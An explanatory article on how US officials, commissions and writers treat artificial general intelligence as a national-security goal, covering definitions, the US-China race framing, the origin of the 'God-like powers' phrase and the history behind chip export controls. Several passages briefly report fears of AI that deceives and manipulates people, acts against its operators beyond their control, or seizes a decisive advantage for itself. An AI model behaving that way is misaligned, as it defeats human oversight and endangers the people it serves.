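# Artificial General Intelligence as a US National-Security Goal, and the Talk of "God-like Powers"

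## What does it mean to make AGI a national-security goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies say they intend to build it. Since about 2022, many US officials, commissions and legislators have also come to treat AGI as a matter of national power. They think the country should build it before China does, because whoever builds it first might keep an advantage over everyone else. The best-known phrase for that advantage, "God-like powers", comes from the news site Axios's account of a January 2025 interview with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

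A company that wants AGI raises money, hires researchers and buys chips. A government that wants it for national security can also spend public money, build on military land, keep results secret, ban exports and prepare attacks on a rival's machines. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy organisation, recommends all five.

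AGI has been linked to military affairs for nearly as long as the term has existed. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Under that definition, systems had to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

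### The basic terms

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI as capable as a good engineer would be valuable largely because its owner could run many copies at once. A superintelligence might produce weapons, strategies or scientific results that no human team would.

Recursive self-improvement is one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research, so progress may speed up. This process could begin before AGI. METR lists systems that fall short of AGI but automate much of AI research and development as a possible accelerator.

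In a contest between countries, AI that speeds up research matters for its effect on a lead. If one country is six months ahead of another and both move at the same steady pace, the gap stays at six months. But suppose the leader's AI systems triple the speed of its research. Over the next six months, the leader makes eighteen months of progress at the old rate while the follower makes six, so the gap grows by a year, to eighteen months.

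A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Even a country with the best army in the world doesn't have one if others can still deter it.

### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition or test. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that each use their own definition. The editors noticed that most of these definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or beyond human level, across a general range of work, and with some autonomy. People disagree about how wide the range must be and how good the work must be.

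Three published definitions of AGI differ widely. METR wrote one. Another is in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The third is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

| Source | How much of the work? | How well? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | At expert level, including complex projects that last months |
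| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | All cognitive domains, and "every task" | As well as humans or better, and beyond "the sharpest human minds" |
| OpenAI | "Most economically valuable work" | Better than humans, and with a high degree of autonomy |

The Commission's definition is odd because it combines AGI in the usual sense, a system as good as humans across all cognitive domains, with superintelligence, a system that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. A reader in Congress could take either one to be what the Commission wanted the country to acquire.

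Other definitions of AGI are based on economic results rather than ability. METR cites one that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits and another at 10% growth in world output. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and placed ChatGPT on the lowest, so by that scale a kind of AGI has existed for years.

People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but didn't define it (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra still fell short of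 the conventional definitions. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

The published scores allow a rough comparison with the three definitions:

- On OpenAI's definition, the case for Astra is arguable. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives it 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. Someone who reads "most" as "more than half", and who trusts such tests to stand in for the economy, could call that AGI.
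- METR's definition is harder to meet. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry a workflow through many steps. It took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, and success at that length is weak evidence about projects that last months.
- The Commission's definition rules Astra out, since one task at which a capable person still does better is enough to fail it.

A system's score on a single test can depend heavily on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small game-like worlds without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, warned that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains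 that this is because closed puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviewed decades of proposed tests, starting with Turing's imitation game, and found none that the field generally accepts.

Newer models have not settled the matter. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* took AGI to mean AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. The same dispute now extends to superintelligence. In November 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*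 (2026) reported.

American law leaves the question open too. U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier draft defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks".

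### Four aims that share a name

Talk of winning at AGI can refer to any of four aims, and speeches and policy papers often run them together.

The goal of building AGI first means that an American company or government programme should build it before anyone else does. The policies that follow are public funding, fast permits for data centres and, at the most extreme, a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Commission recommended such a programme for AGI in 2024.

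Denying AGI to a rival means slowing the other side down. The main tool is export controls, government rules that restrict the sale abroad of goods such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. A firm that wants to sell a controlled chip to a buyer in China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, and the bureau can refuse. Chips are a natural target because frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, need so much compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors. Chips are also physical goods, which a government can stop at a border far more easily than ideas.

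Guarding against AGI's dangers is a separate goal, because the danger may come from an American system as easily as from a Chinese one. METR describes how AGI could help people make biological weapons, break into computer networks or manipulate the public. It also describes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Testing, security rules and ways for humans to override a system all serve this goal.

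The last aim, leading in AI generally, does not require AGI. Many economists and strategists regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose value comes from its spread through the whole economy. This spread into everyday use across firms, agencies and armed forces is called diffusion. A country could lead in diffusion with models slightly behind the best.

Some policies serve several of these aims. Better security at AI laboratories keeps a rival from stealing a model and keeps the model away from criminals. Other policies help one aim but harm another. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a system to act as its operators intend. The strategy puts fast adoption ahead of protection against AI's dangers, and Kraus thinks it may weaken the safety testing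 that Congress ordered in the same defence act.

Chip sales pose a similar choice. Kraus describes the Trump administration's moves to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China as a notable exception to a policy of separating the two countries' technology. Such sales bring revenue to American firms and keep foreign developers using American hardware, which could help the United States lead in AI generally, but they also give Chinese laboratories more compute.

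Denial can also add to the dangers. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others have turned against the United States. A rival that learns of such plans has a reason to hide its work, hurry it, or prepare an attack of its own. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened, and they respond in kind.

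Researchers disagree about whether building AGI quickly conflicts with keeping it safe. In the papers by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be more stable, since the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives is the riskiest. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because it rewards those who cut corners.

### Who weighs the aims

In the executive branch, reconciling such aims falls largely to the National Security Council, where the president considers security and foreign policy with senior advisers and cabinet members. Its staff works at the White House under the national security adviser, the post Sullivan held, and brings together departments that often want different things. For example, Commerce may hear from chip firms that want to export, while Defense worries about where the chips will end up.

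Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Its 12 members hold hearings, publish an annual report and recommend laws. They cannot pass laws, fund programmes or give orders to agencies, so their recommendations are advice to Congress, not American policy.

### The chain of claims behind the goal

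Leading in AI generally needs little argument; most governments would like to. Building AGI first, as an urgent aim of national security, rests on more specific claims:

1. AGI is near, so decisions taken now will affect who gets it.
2. AGI arrives at a recognisable point, so it makes sense to speak of who has it and who does not.
3. The first country to hold it gains lasting dominance.
4. A rival, which in practice means China, is racing for it.

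Together these claims produce the race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China with a finish line and one winner. Without any one of them, a different policy starts to look sensible. If AGI were decades away, a crash programme today would buy chips that would be obsolete long before they mattered. If AI capability rose gradually and never crossed a clear threshold, a government would do better to track the gap between the two countries than to prepare for a single date. If latecomers could catch up, being first might bring only a year or two of profit. And if China were not racing, the United States could slow down for safety without letting anyone else win.

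Advocates seldom set out all four claims, though the Special Competitive Studies Project comes close. In its memo, the Project expected "the next level of AGI" in 2025, described the two largest economies as openly competing for leadership, and said the right programme could "secure dominance for the next century". But the memo does not identify a recognisable point. It uses DeepMind's scale, on which AGI comes in levels, and does not say which level would bring the century of dominance.

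The word "race" is just as loosely defined. The papers by Kreps and colleagues share no definition of it, and several describe a competition for an unspecified weapon that AGI would make possible. The papers' editors cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China.

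## Who spoke of "God-like powers", and what else have officials said?

The phrase comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of 18 January 2025, by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. Sullivan had phoned them with three days left in his job. They wrote that the government would have to join forces with AI companies, protect America's early lead and "shape the global rules for using potentially God-like powers, he says". The column puts quotation marks around many of Sullivan's other remarks but not around those words, so "God-like powers" is the columnists' paraphrase.

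Sullivan may still have said "God-like" on the phone. But VandeHei and Allen are fond of this kind of language. In the same column they call technology executives "the AI gods" and "the godfathers of tech", and they begin one passage with "To distill Sullivan" and then continue in their own words.

In the columnists' direct quotations, Sullivan mostly worries about harms that spread. He lists "the democratization of extremely powerful and lethal weapons", job losses and "an avalanche of misinformation". Democratization is the opposite of a monopoly, because the danger is that too many people have the capability. He also says "I personally am not an AI doomer", and that the country can seize AI's opportunities if it manages the risks. According to the columnists, he thought Trump should try, as Biden had, to work with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, as countries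 had done for nuclear weapons.

The column is an odd source for the idea of a single, lasting winner. VandeHei and Allen open by asking whether China or America "prevails in the AI arms race", but later write that "there won't be one winner". They expect both countries to have very advanced AI, and others to match each advance soon afterwards through research, hacking or spying, as Russia did with the atomic bomb. They don't make clear whether this is Sullivan's view or their own. They also report that Biden's senior officials told them privately that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead, again paraphrasing: "Nothing else matters, they basically said."

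No other American official seems to have spoken of "God-like powers". The closest remark came from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who spoke of a "digital god". People in the technology industry had used a similar phrase earlier.

### An older phrase from the industry

In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published a Financial Times article titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He chose the name because he thought a three-letter acronym "doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent", as quoted in Omaar (2023), *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. He used it to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and "can transform the world around it".

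Hogarth used "God-like" to describe a machine that acts, while the later Axios column used it to describe powers that people use and can write rules for. A reader who knows only the Axios phrase could easily picture a weapon under a government's control, but Hogarth was worried about a machine that nobody controls.

Schumer's remark is closer to what Hogarth meant. On 6 December 2023, Schumer opened a Senate forum on long-term risks and doomsday scenarios. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, listed possible topics, including the push to build AI so powerful "that we would see it as a 'digital god'". The inner quotation marks are in his prepared text, which suggests that he was borrowing the phrase. He also asked everyone in the room for "new metaphors and analogies", because he was tired of comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear weapons. He thought AI was more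 harmful than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power.

### Sullivan in his own words

Sullivan spoke about AI at length on at least three other occasions, and the transcripts are a better guide to his views than the column.

In October 2024 he gave a speech at the National War College, which the White House published as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said he had spent four years asking company heads, researchers and others what to expect from AI, and their answers ranged widely. Some thought it would go on improving exponentially and transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, so applying existing systems would matter most. He didn't choose between them, and said his job was to have the government ready for every scenario. His warning about China in that speech was that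 the United States might have the best models and still lose because a rival put its own into use faster, a concern that had little to do with who reached AGI first.

Three months later, on 13 January 2025, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest geopolitical threat to the country. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025), records his answer. Sullivan mentioned China and Russia, then said he would answer differently. He called the speed with which AI would transform the world the "most consequential thing happening in the world right now". He said AI would work either for the United States or against it, so the country had to "stay ahead" and "shape the rules of the road". If China determined the future of AI, he added, the stakes would be "just profound". He did not mention AGI or superintelligence in this answer.

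That afternoon, the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reported Sullivan's remark as a statement about a threat. Sullivan had said "consequential", which covers good as well as harm, and had also talked about an opportunity. Small changes like this are common in reports of what officials believe about AGI. The Axios column appeared five days later.

Sullivan gave his fullest account of his views on AGI in the summer of 2025, after he had left office, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. Asked how "AGI pilled" he was, he replied that governments should plan for transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility", but he said it was not certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He sorted the issues into security, economics, society and existential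 questions, and called the existential ones "too imponderable at the moment". When pressed, he insisted that he did take them seriously. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years, sent it to many people and phoned some of them to ask how right it was.

He was firmer on China, defending export controls by arguing that advanced chips could help build AI that gives its owner "a massive military and intelligence advantage". He did not say that the advantage would last forever, or that the second country to build such AI would get nothing. He wanted the two countries to compete hard and keep talking, since he expected them to coexist as major powers indefinitely.

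### Danger, prize and rivalry

Other officials and legislators have made three kinds of claims. Some describe AGI or superintelligence as a danger to everyone, whoever builds it. Some describe it as a prize because of what its owner could do to others. Some talk about beating China at AI without mentioning AGI. The kinds overlap, and a few speakers make all three.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired a hearing in September 2024 at which former employees of AI companies testified. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he describes AI as smart as people as "very far from science fiction" and relays a prediction that it would arrive in one to three years. He feared that it would deceive and manipulate people and have "a mind of its own when it comes to warfare". Because he feared how the machine itself would behave, it would make little difference which country had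 it.

In June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democratic representative from Hawaii, extended the same worry to other countries. She called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". In questions reproduced in If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, she asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She was worried that a rival might fail to control its AI, whereas the race framing treats a rival's success as the danger.

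By September 2026, at least one senator, the Vermont independent Bernie Sanders, had called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He did so on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for one. He argued that the people building the technology admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", as Common Dreams reported the following week.

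Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, made the most direct case for AGI as a national-security goal in March 2025, two months after leaving office. He told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" would follow from "getting to A.G.I. or transformative A.I.", and that keeping the US lead was fundamental to national security. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus quotes these words and asks whether a six-month lead would become permanent thanks to some weapon that nobody could copy or defeat, or would add a little to economic output. He complained that the interview was short on detailed scenarios. The complaint is fair, because the quoted words support the claim that AGI would bring great capabilities, but not the stronger claim that it would shut everyone else out.

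Buchanan also called for "intellectual humility". Marcus first took this as doubt about when AGI would arrive. Klein wrote to him suggesting that Buchanan had meant doubt about what to do, and Marcus conceded that Klein might well be right. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thinks AI of this kind will likely arrive before the end of the decade. By September 2026 he was talking more about danger. He told the reporters Sanger and Volz that rapid progress raised "urgent questions about biological risks and loss of control" and that the world had "missed its chance to be too early" in responding.

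Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a U.S. House committee on 25 June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China. One was a familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he thought America could win. The other was a race to superintelligence, which "cannot be won – only survived", according to his statement as published by the House.

A few weeks earlier Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, had given a longer version to a friendlier audience. There he said that AGI "could mean decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage", which is as strong a statement of the prize as any former official has made. It seems to clash with the claim that nobody can win. His reasoning was roughly this:

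1. Countries that believe in a permanent advantage will be tempted to attack first, by sabotage, assassination or war, before a rival gets there.
2. Nobody yet knows how to build very advanced AI that its makers can reliably steer.
3. So a country that arrives first may not control what it has built, and it may have started a war on the way.

He concluded that Washington probably needed "a grand bargain with the Chinese", but before the committee he asked for something milder, "a narrow bilateral dialogue". He had also said in the talk that nobody could win a race to superintelligence "or AGI itself", but his testimony mentioned only superintelligence. A committee member who heard only the testimony could conclude that AGI short of superintelligence was still worth racing for.

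The hearing was mostly about how to "beat China", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, but it also included a substantive discussion of safety. Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought it unusual for Congress to discuss real AGI issues even in part. Around the same time, another American politician, quoted on the website If Anyone Builds It, described a widely shared view that AI would reach "an escape velocity" after some threshold, with implications for which country leads and whether AI benefits humanity. The website accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence and collects statements that show alarm, so its quotations are not a representative sample of what Congress thinks.

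**Rivalry without AGI.** In June 2026, three senior Republicans spoke about the AI contest with China within a few days of each other. Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) reproduces an article that quotes them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, and thought China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was in front. Banks, who represents Indiana, spoke of "a moral race". Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said AI could "create superpowers" and compared it to the spider that bit Peter Parker, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain.

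Mast's comic-book language is about as grand as "God-like powers", but the example he gave was modest. In his example, if an American model can find weaknesses in computer systems six days before a Chinese model can, the United States has six days to repair them. If the Chinese model is six days ahead, China has six days to break in. This doesn't require AGI or lasting dominance. The advantage ends when the other side catches up or the weaknesses are fixed, and the country has to regain it with the next model.

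Trump has been the bluntest. On 10 September 2026, a reporter asked whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Sanger and Volz. He was concerned that the United States would end up in "a very bad position" if it failed to "win AI", and added that it was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". He didn't say what winning would consist of, so it could equally mean leading in AGI, chip sales or the number of factories that use AI.

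Some officials reject parts of the case. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as a media operation "designed to scare the public". Trump also rejects the danger but accepts the argument about rivalry. Sullivan takes the danger seriously but doubts that AGI is certain to arrive soon.

The claim about a prize is the least common of the three in these statements. Buchanan and Beall made it most clearly, and Sullivan came close when he defended export controls. All three had left the executive branch by then. People may speak more freely after leaving office, which would fit with the private conversations that VandeHei and Allen describe. But the officials in those conversations apparently talked about China, and someone can want to stay ahead of China without believing in AGI.

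### The charge of eschatology

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks the whole conversation about AGI has gone wrong. His essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), compares talk of AGI to eschatology, or prophecy about the end of the world. The story has a date (2027, say), a godlike machine, a time of chaos, salvation for the faithful who upload their minds, and ruin for those left behind. It also has a *katechon*, a theological term for whatever holds back the end. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, the katechon is a worldwide moratorium. For the investor Peter Thiel, it is military competition, and he sees global regulation as the work of the antichrist.

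The scatology in the title is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who wants to persuade and doesn't care whether it is true. Lindsay sees strong incentives for it, because AI companies and defence contractors can use hopes of AGI and fears of Chinese AGI to sell products. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the story treats the race as if it had its own momentum, which excuses governments that "sit on their hands" while existing AI affects people's lives. Beall, who believes in AGI, has the same complaint about people in Washington who tell him that nothing can stop the race.

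In his most unusual argument, Lindsay applies the principle of explosion, by which anything follows from a contradiction, to a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. He finds that AI in the book will be both a key determinant of order and a destabilising force, and that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will kill with great precision. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any claim Q. If P is also false, Q must be true. So a writer who accepts both P and its denial can prove that AGI will bring utopia, tyranny or extinction.

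The principle is sound, but it requires a real contradiction, and these examples don't quite contain one. Nuclear weapons helped keep order between the superpowers and also threatened to destroy it. A general can have very accurate missiles and poor information about where to aim them. Lindsay has a better case with a looser complaint, that a forecast that allows for hegemony, anarchy, order and chaos gives a planner very little information. Even then, a planner can prepare for the range of outcomes, and Sullivan's War College speech is an example of that approach.

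Lindsay also makes a direct, non-theological argument against AGI. Military decisions run through a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Machines can observe and act, and AI can now fill in missing data. But the cycle depends on judgement about goals and values, which Lindsay thinks remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age because computers do not care about anything. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero.

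Much of Lindsay's argument depends on his definition of AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognition in all areas. That is a very high bar, like the U.S.-China Commission's "every task", and AI could do most paid work without meeting it. Even if he is right that people must supply the judgement and set the goals, a government could do that and let machines do nearly everything else, which might give it a very large advantage over a rival without such machines. I would still keep his list of ordinary failures that grand talk can hide, even if AGI is coming: commanders who trust automated weapons too much, long wars that AI was supposed to shorten, and officers who can no longer think without AI.

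### Do metaphors predict policy?

Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had attacked the religious language two years before Lindsay, at the forum Schumer opened. She told the senators that critics who accuse scientists of "playing God" are telling a story about hubris, not describing a fact. She recalled that journalists had called the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, a "God machine". People feared it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but it did not.

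The same example shows the limits of her argument. Physicists used the collider to find the Higgs boson, which was real despite the silly name a popular book had given it, "the God particle". The fear of a black hole was expressed in similar language but came to nothing, so the language didn't help anyone tell what was real. Omaar seems to accept this, since she didn't ask the senators to ignore AGI. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on a definition of AGI, build tests for it and decide in advance whom to notify if a system passed.

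Metaphors are also a poor guide to what a speaker wants done:

| Speaker | Image | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, 2023 | "God-like AI" | Slow the race down |
| Schumer, 2023 | "Digital god" | Consider guardrails, "in concrete and sober terms" |
| Beall, May 2025 | "Moloch or Satan", for the race itself | Export controls, faster military adoption and a treaty with China |
| Thiel, as Lindsay describes him | The antichrist, for global regulation | Military competition |
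| Mast, 2026 | Superhero and supervillain | Stay ahead of China |
| Trump, September 2026 | None | "Win AI" |

Hogarth and Thiel both use religious imagery but want nearly opposite things. Trump wants to win and uses no imagery. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began his prepared remarks on AI for a conservative conference with the epic of Gilgamesh, but a listener could not infer his position on chip exports from that reference.

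The term "God-like" matters for policy because it makes AGI sound like something a country either has or lacks. Most of the practical questions are about degree, such as how far ahead one country is, at which tasks, and for how long. Mast's figure of six days could be wrong, but an analyst could check it against the dates on which American and Chinese models first find the same flaws.

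## How did the idea reach the White House?

The claim that the first country with AGI would dominate the others combines an idea about machines with an idea about states. The idea about machines is decades older, and most of the people who developed it were not thinking about China.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn, until they far surpassed human intelligence. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people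 needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in a 1993 essay, and TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* now credits Vinge with the line about the explosion. Vinge added that competition would keep progress going even if every government were in "deadly fear" of such machines. Each advance in automation brought such large economic and military advantages, he wrote, that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

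Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether one project could get so far ahead during an intelligence explosion that nobody could catch it. His answer depended on how long it took to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it took days, the leader would probably finish before the next project started, which could give it a decisive strategic advantage. If it took decades, others would have time to copy the leader and several projects might arrive together, making it harder for any one of them to gain that advantage.

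The holder of that advantage could be a company, a government or the AI itself, and Bostrom worried most about the AI. He discussed states, including the few years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, but great-power rivalry was not his subject. He feared that competing developers would skimp on safety, and he wanted them to collaborate. People who apply his term to the United States and China often repeat his conclusion about dominance but omit his condition about speed.

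### China's plan and the American commission

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race began that year. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

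Nearly all of this was about AI in general, with at least one exception. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later attributed the claim to salesmanship.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. The commissioners wanted more federal research money, a much larger Pentagon budget for AI, closer work with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips.

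AGI was a very small part of the report. The commissioners wanted the government to monitor more general AI, and they wanted such systems to stay in line with human goals. They did not argue that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They also rejected the comparison with the Moon landing, because AI was not a single breakthrough. So the main official case for controlling chipmaking tools was written before AGI became a common topic in Washington, and it did not depend on AGI.

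Sullivan spoke at the commission's summit that July. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), he listed the stakes as networked surveillance, automated disinformation, rivals' control over supply chains, and their growing access to sensitive data through the software and hardware they sold abroad. A government could worry about all four without expecting AI to become much more capable.

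### The people and their funder

Three people connect the researchers who took AGI seriously with the White House, which wrote the controls. According to Transformer, which cites a report in WIRED, the key work on the controls came from a group who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

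Jason Matheny studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He later ran the intelligence agencies' research arm, founded CSET in 2019 and sat on Schmidt's commission. In 2021 he joined the White House to work on technology and national security. He left in the summer of 2022, before the chip controls came out, to run RAND, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon.

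Tarun Chhabra's background was in China policy as much as in AI. He had worked at CSET and the Brookings Institution before becoming the National Security Council's senior director for technology. He now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

Ben Buchanan studied cyber operations and AI at Georgetown and CSET before he became Biden's adviser. In a 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad*, he explained machine learning as the product of algorithms, data and computing power. This breakdown is useful to a government that wants to slow a rival down, because it can consider which ingredient to withhold. Computing power was the obvious choice, since the most advanced chips came from a handful of factories.

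Open Philanthropy gave CSET its founding grant of $55 million. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation, which spends heavily on preventing global catastrophes. It also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article.

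These links are good evidence that some people close to the decision knew the arguments of Good and Bostrom, but weaker evidence of what those people wanted. Someone at a foundation that fears catastrophe could favour chip controls to help America win, to leave more time for safety research, or to stop a nuclear-armed rival from buying American supercomputers. Many officials with no connection to the foundation also wanted the controls.

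### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022 Sullivan spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had set up to carry on the commission's work. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) announced the most important change in American policy on chip exports in decades. The United States had long used a "sliding scale" that let exporters sell China better products as American technology improved, so long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said this no longer suited the strategic environment. The United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which hold the data.

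The old rule allowed China to improve at about the American pace. Under the new rule, every Chinese advance in these chips is a problem, even if American firms advance just as quickly. Sullivan also went further than Schmidt's commission, whose target of staying two generations ahead was a version of the old rule. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) later described a "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations ahead, which makes his position sound closer to the old rule than it was.

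Sullivan's stated reason for wanting the largest possible lead was the "foundational nature" of chips, which go into almost everything else. A believer in a decisive strategic advantage would also want such a lead, but Sullivan did not give that reason. He listed AI with microelectronics and quantum computing, and ranked biotechnology and clean energy equally with computing. He did not mention AGI in the speech. He mentioned the Manhattan Project only to say that the $52 billion Congress had approved for American chipmaking was more than the bomb had cost in real terms.

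He used Russia as an example of what export controls could do. He said sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could be a "strategic asset" that imposed costs on adversaries and wore down their forces over time. The example did not address how capable an adversary's AI might become.

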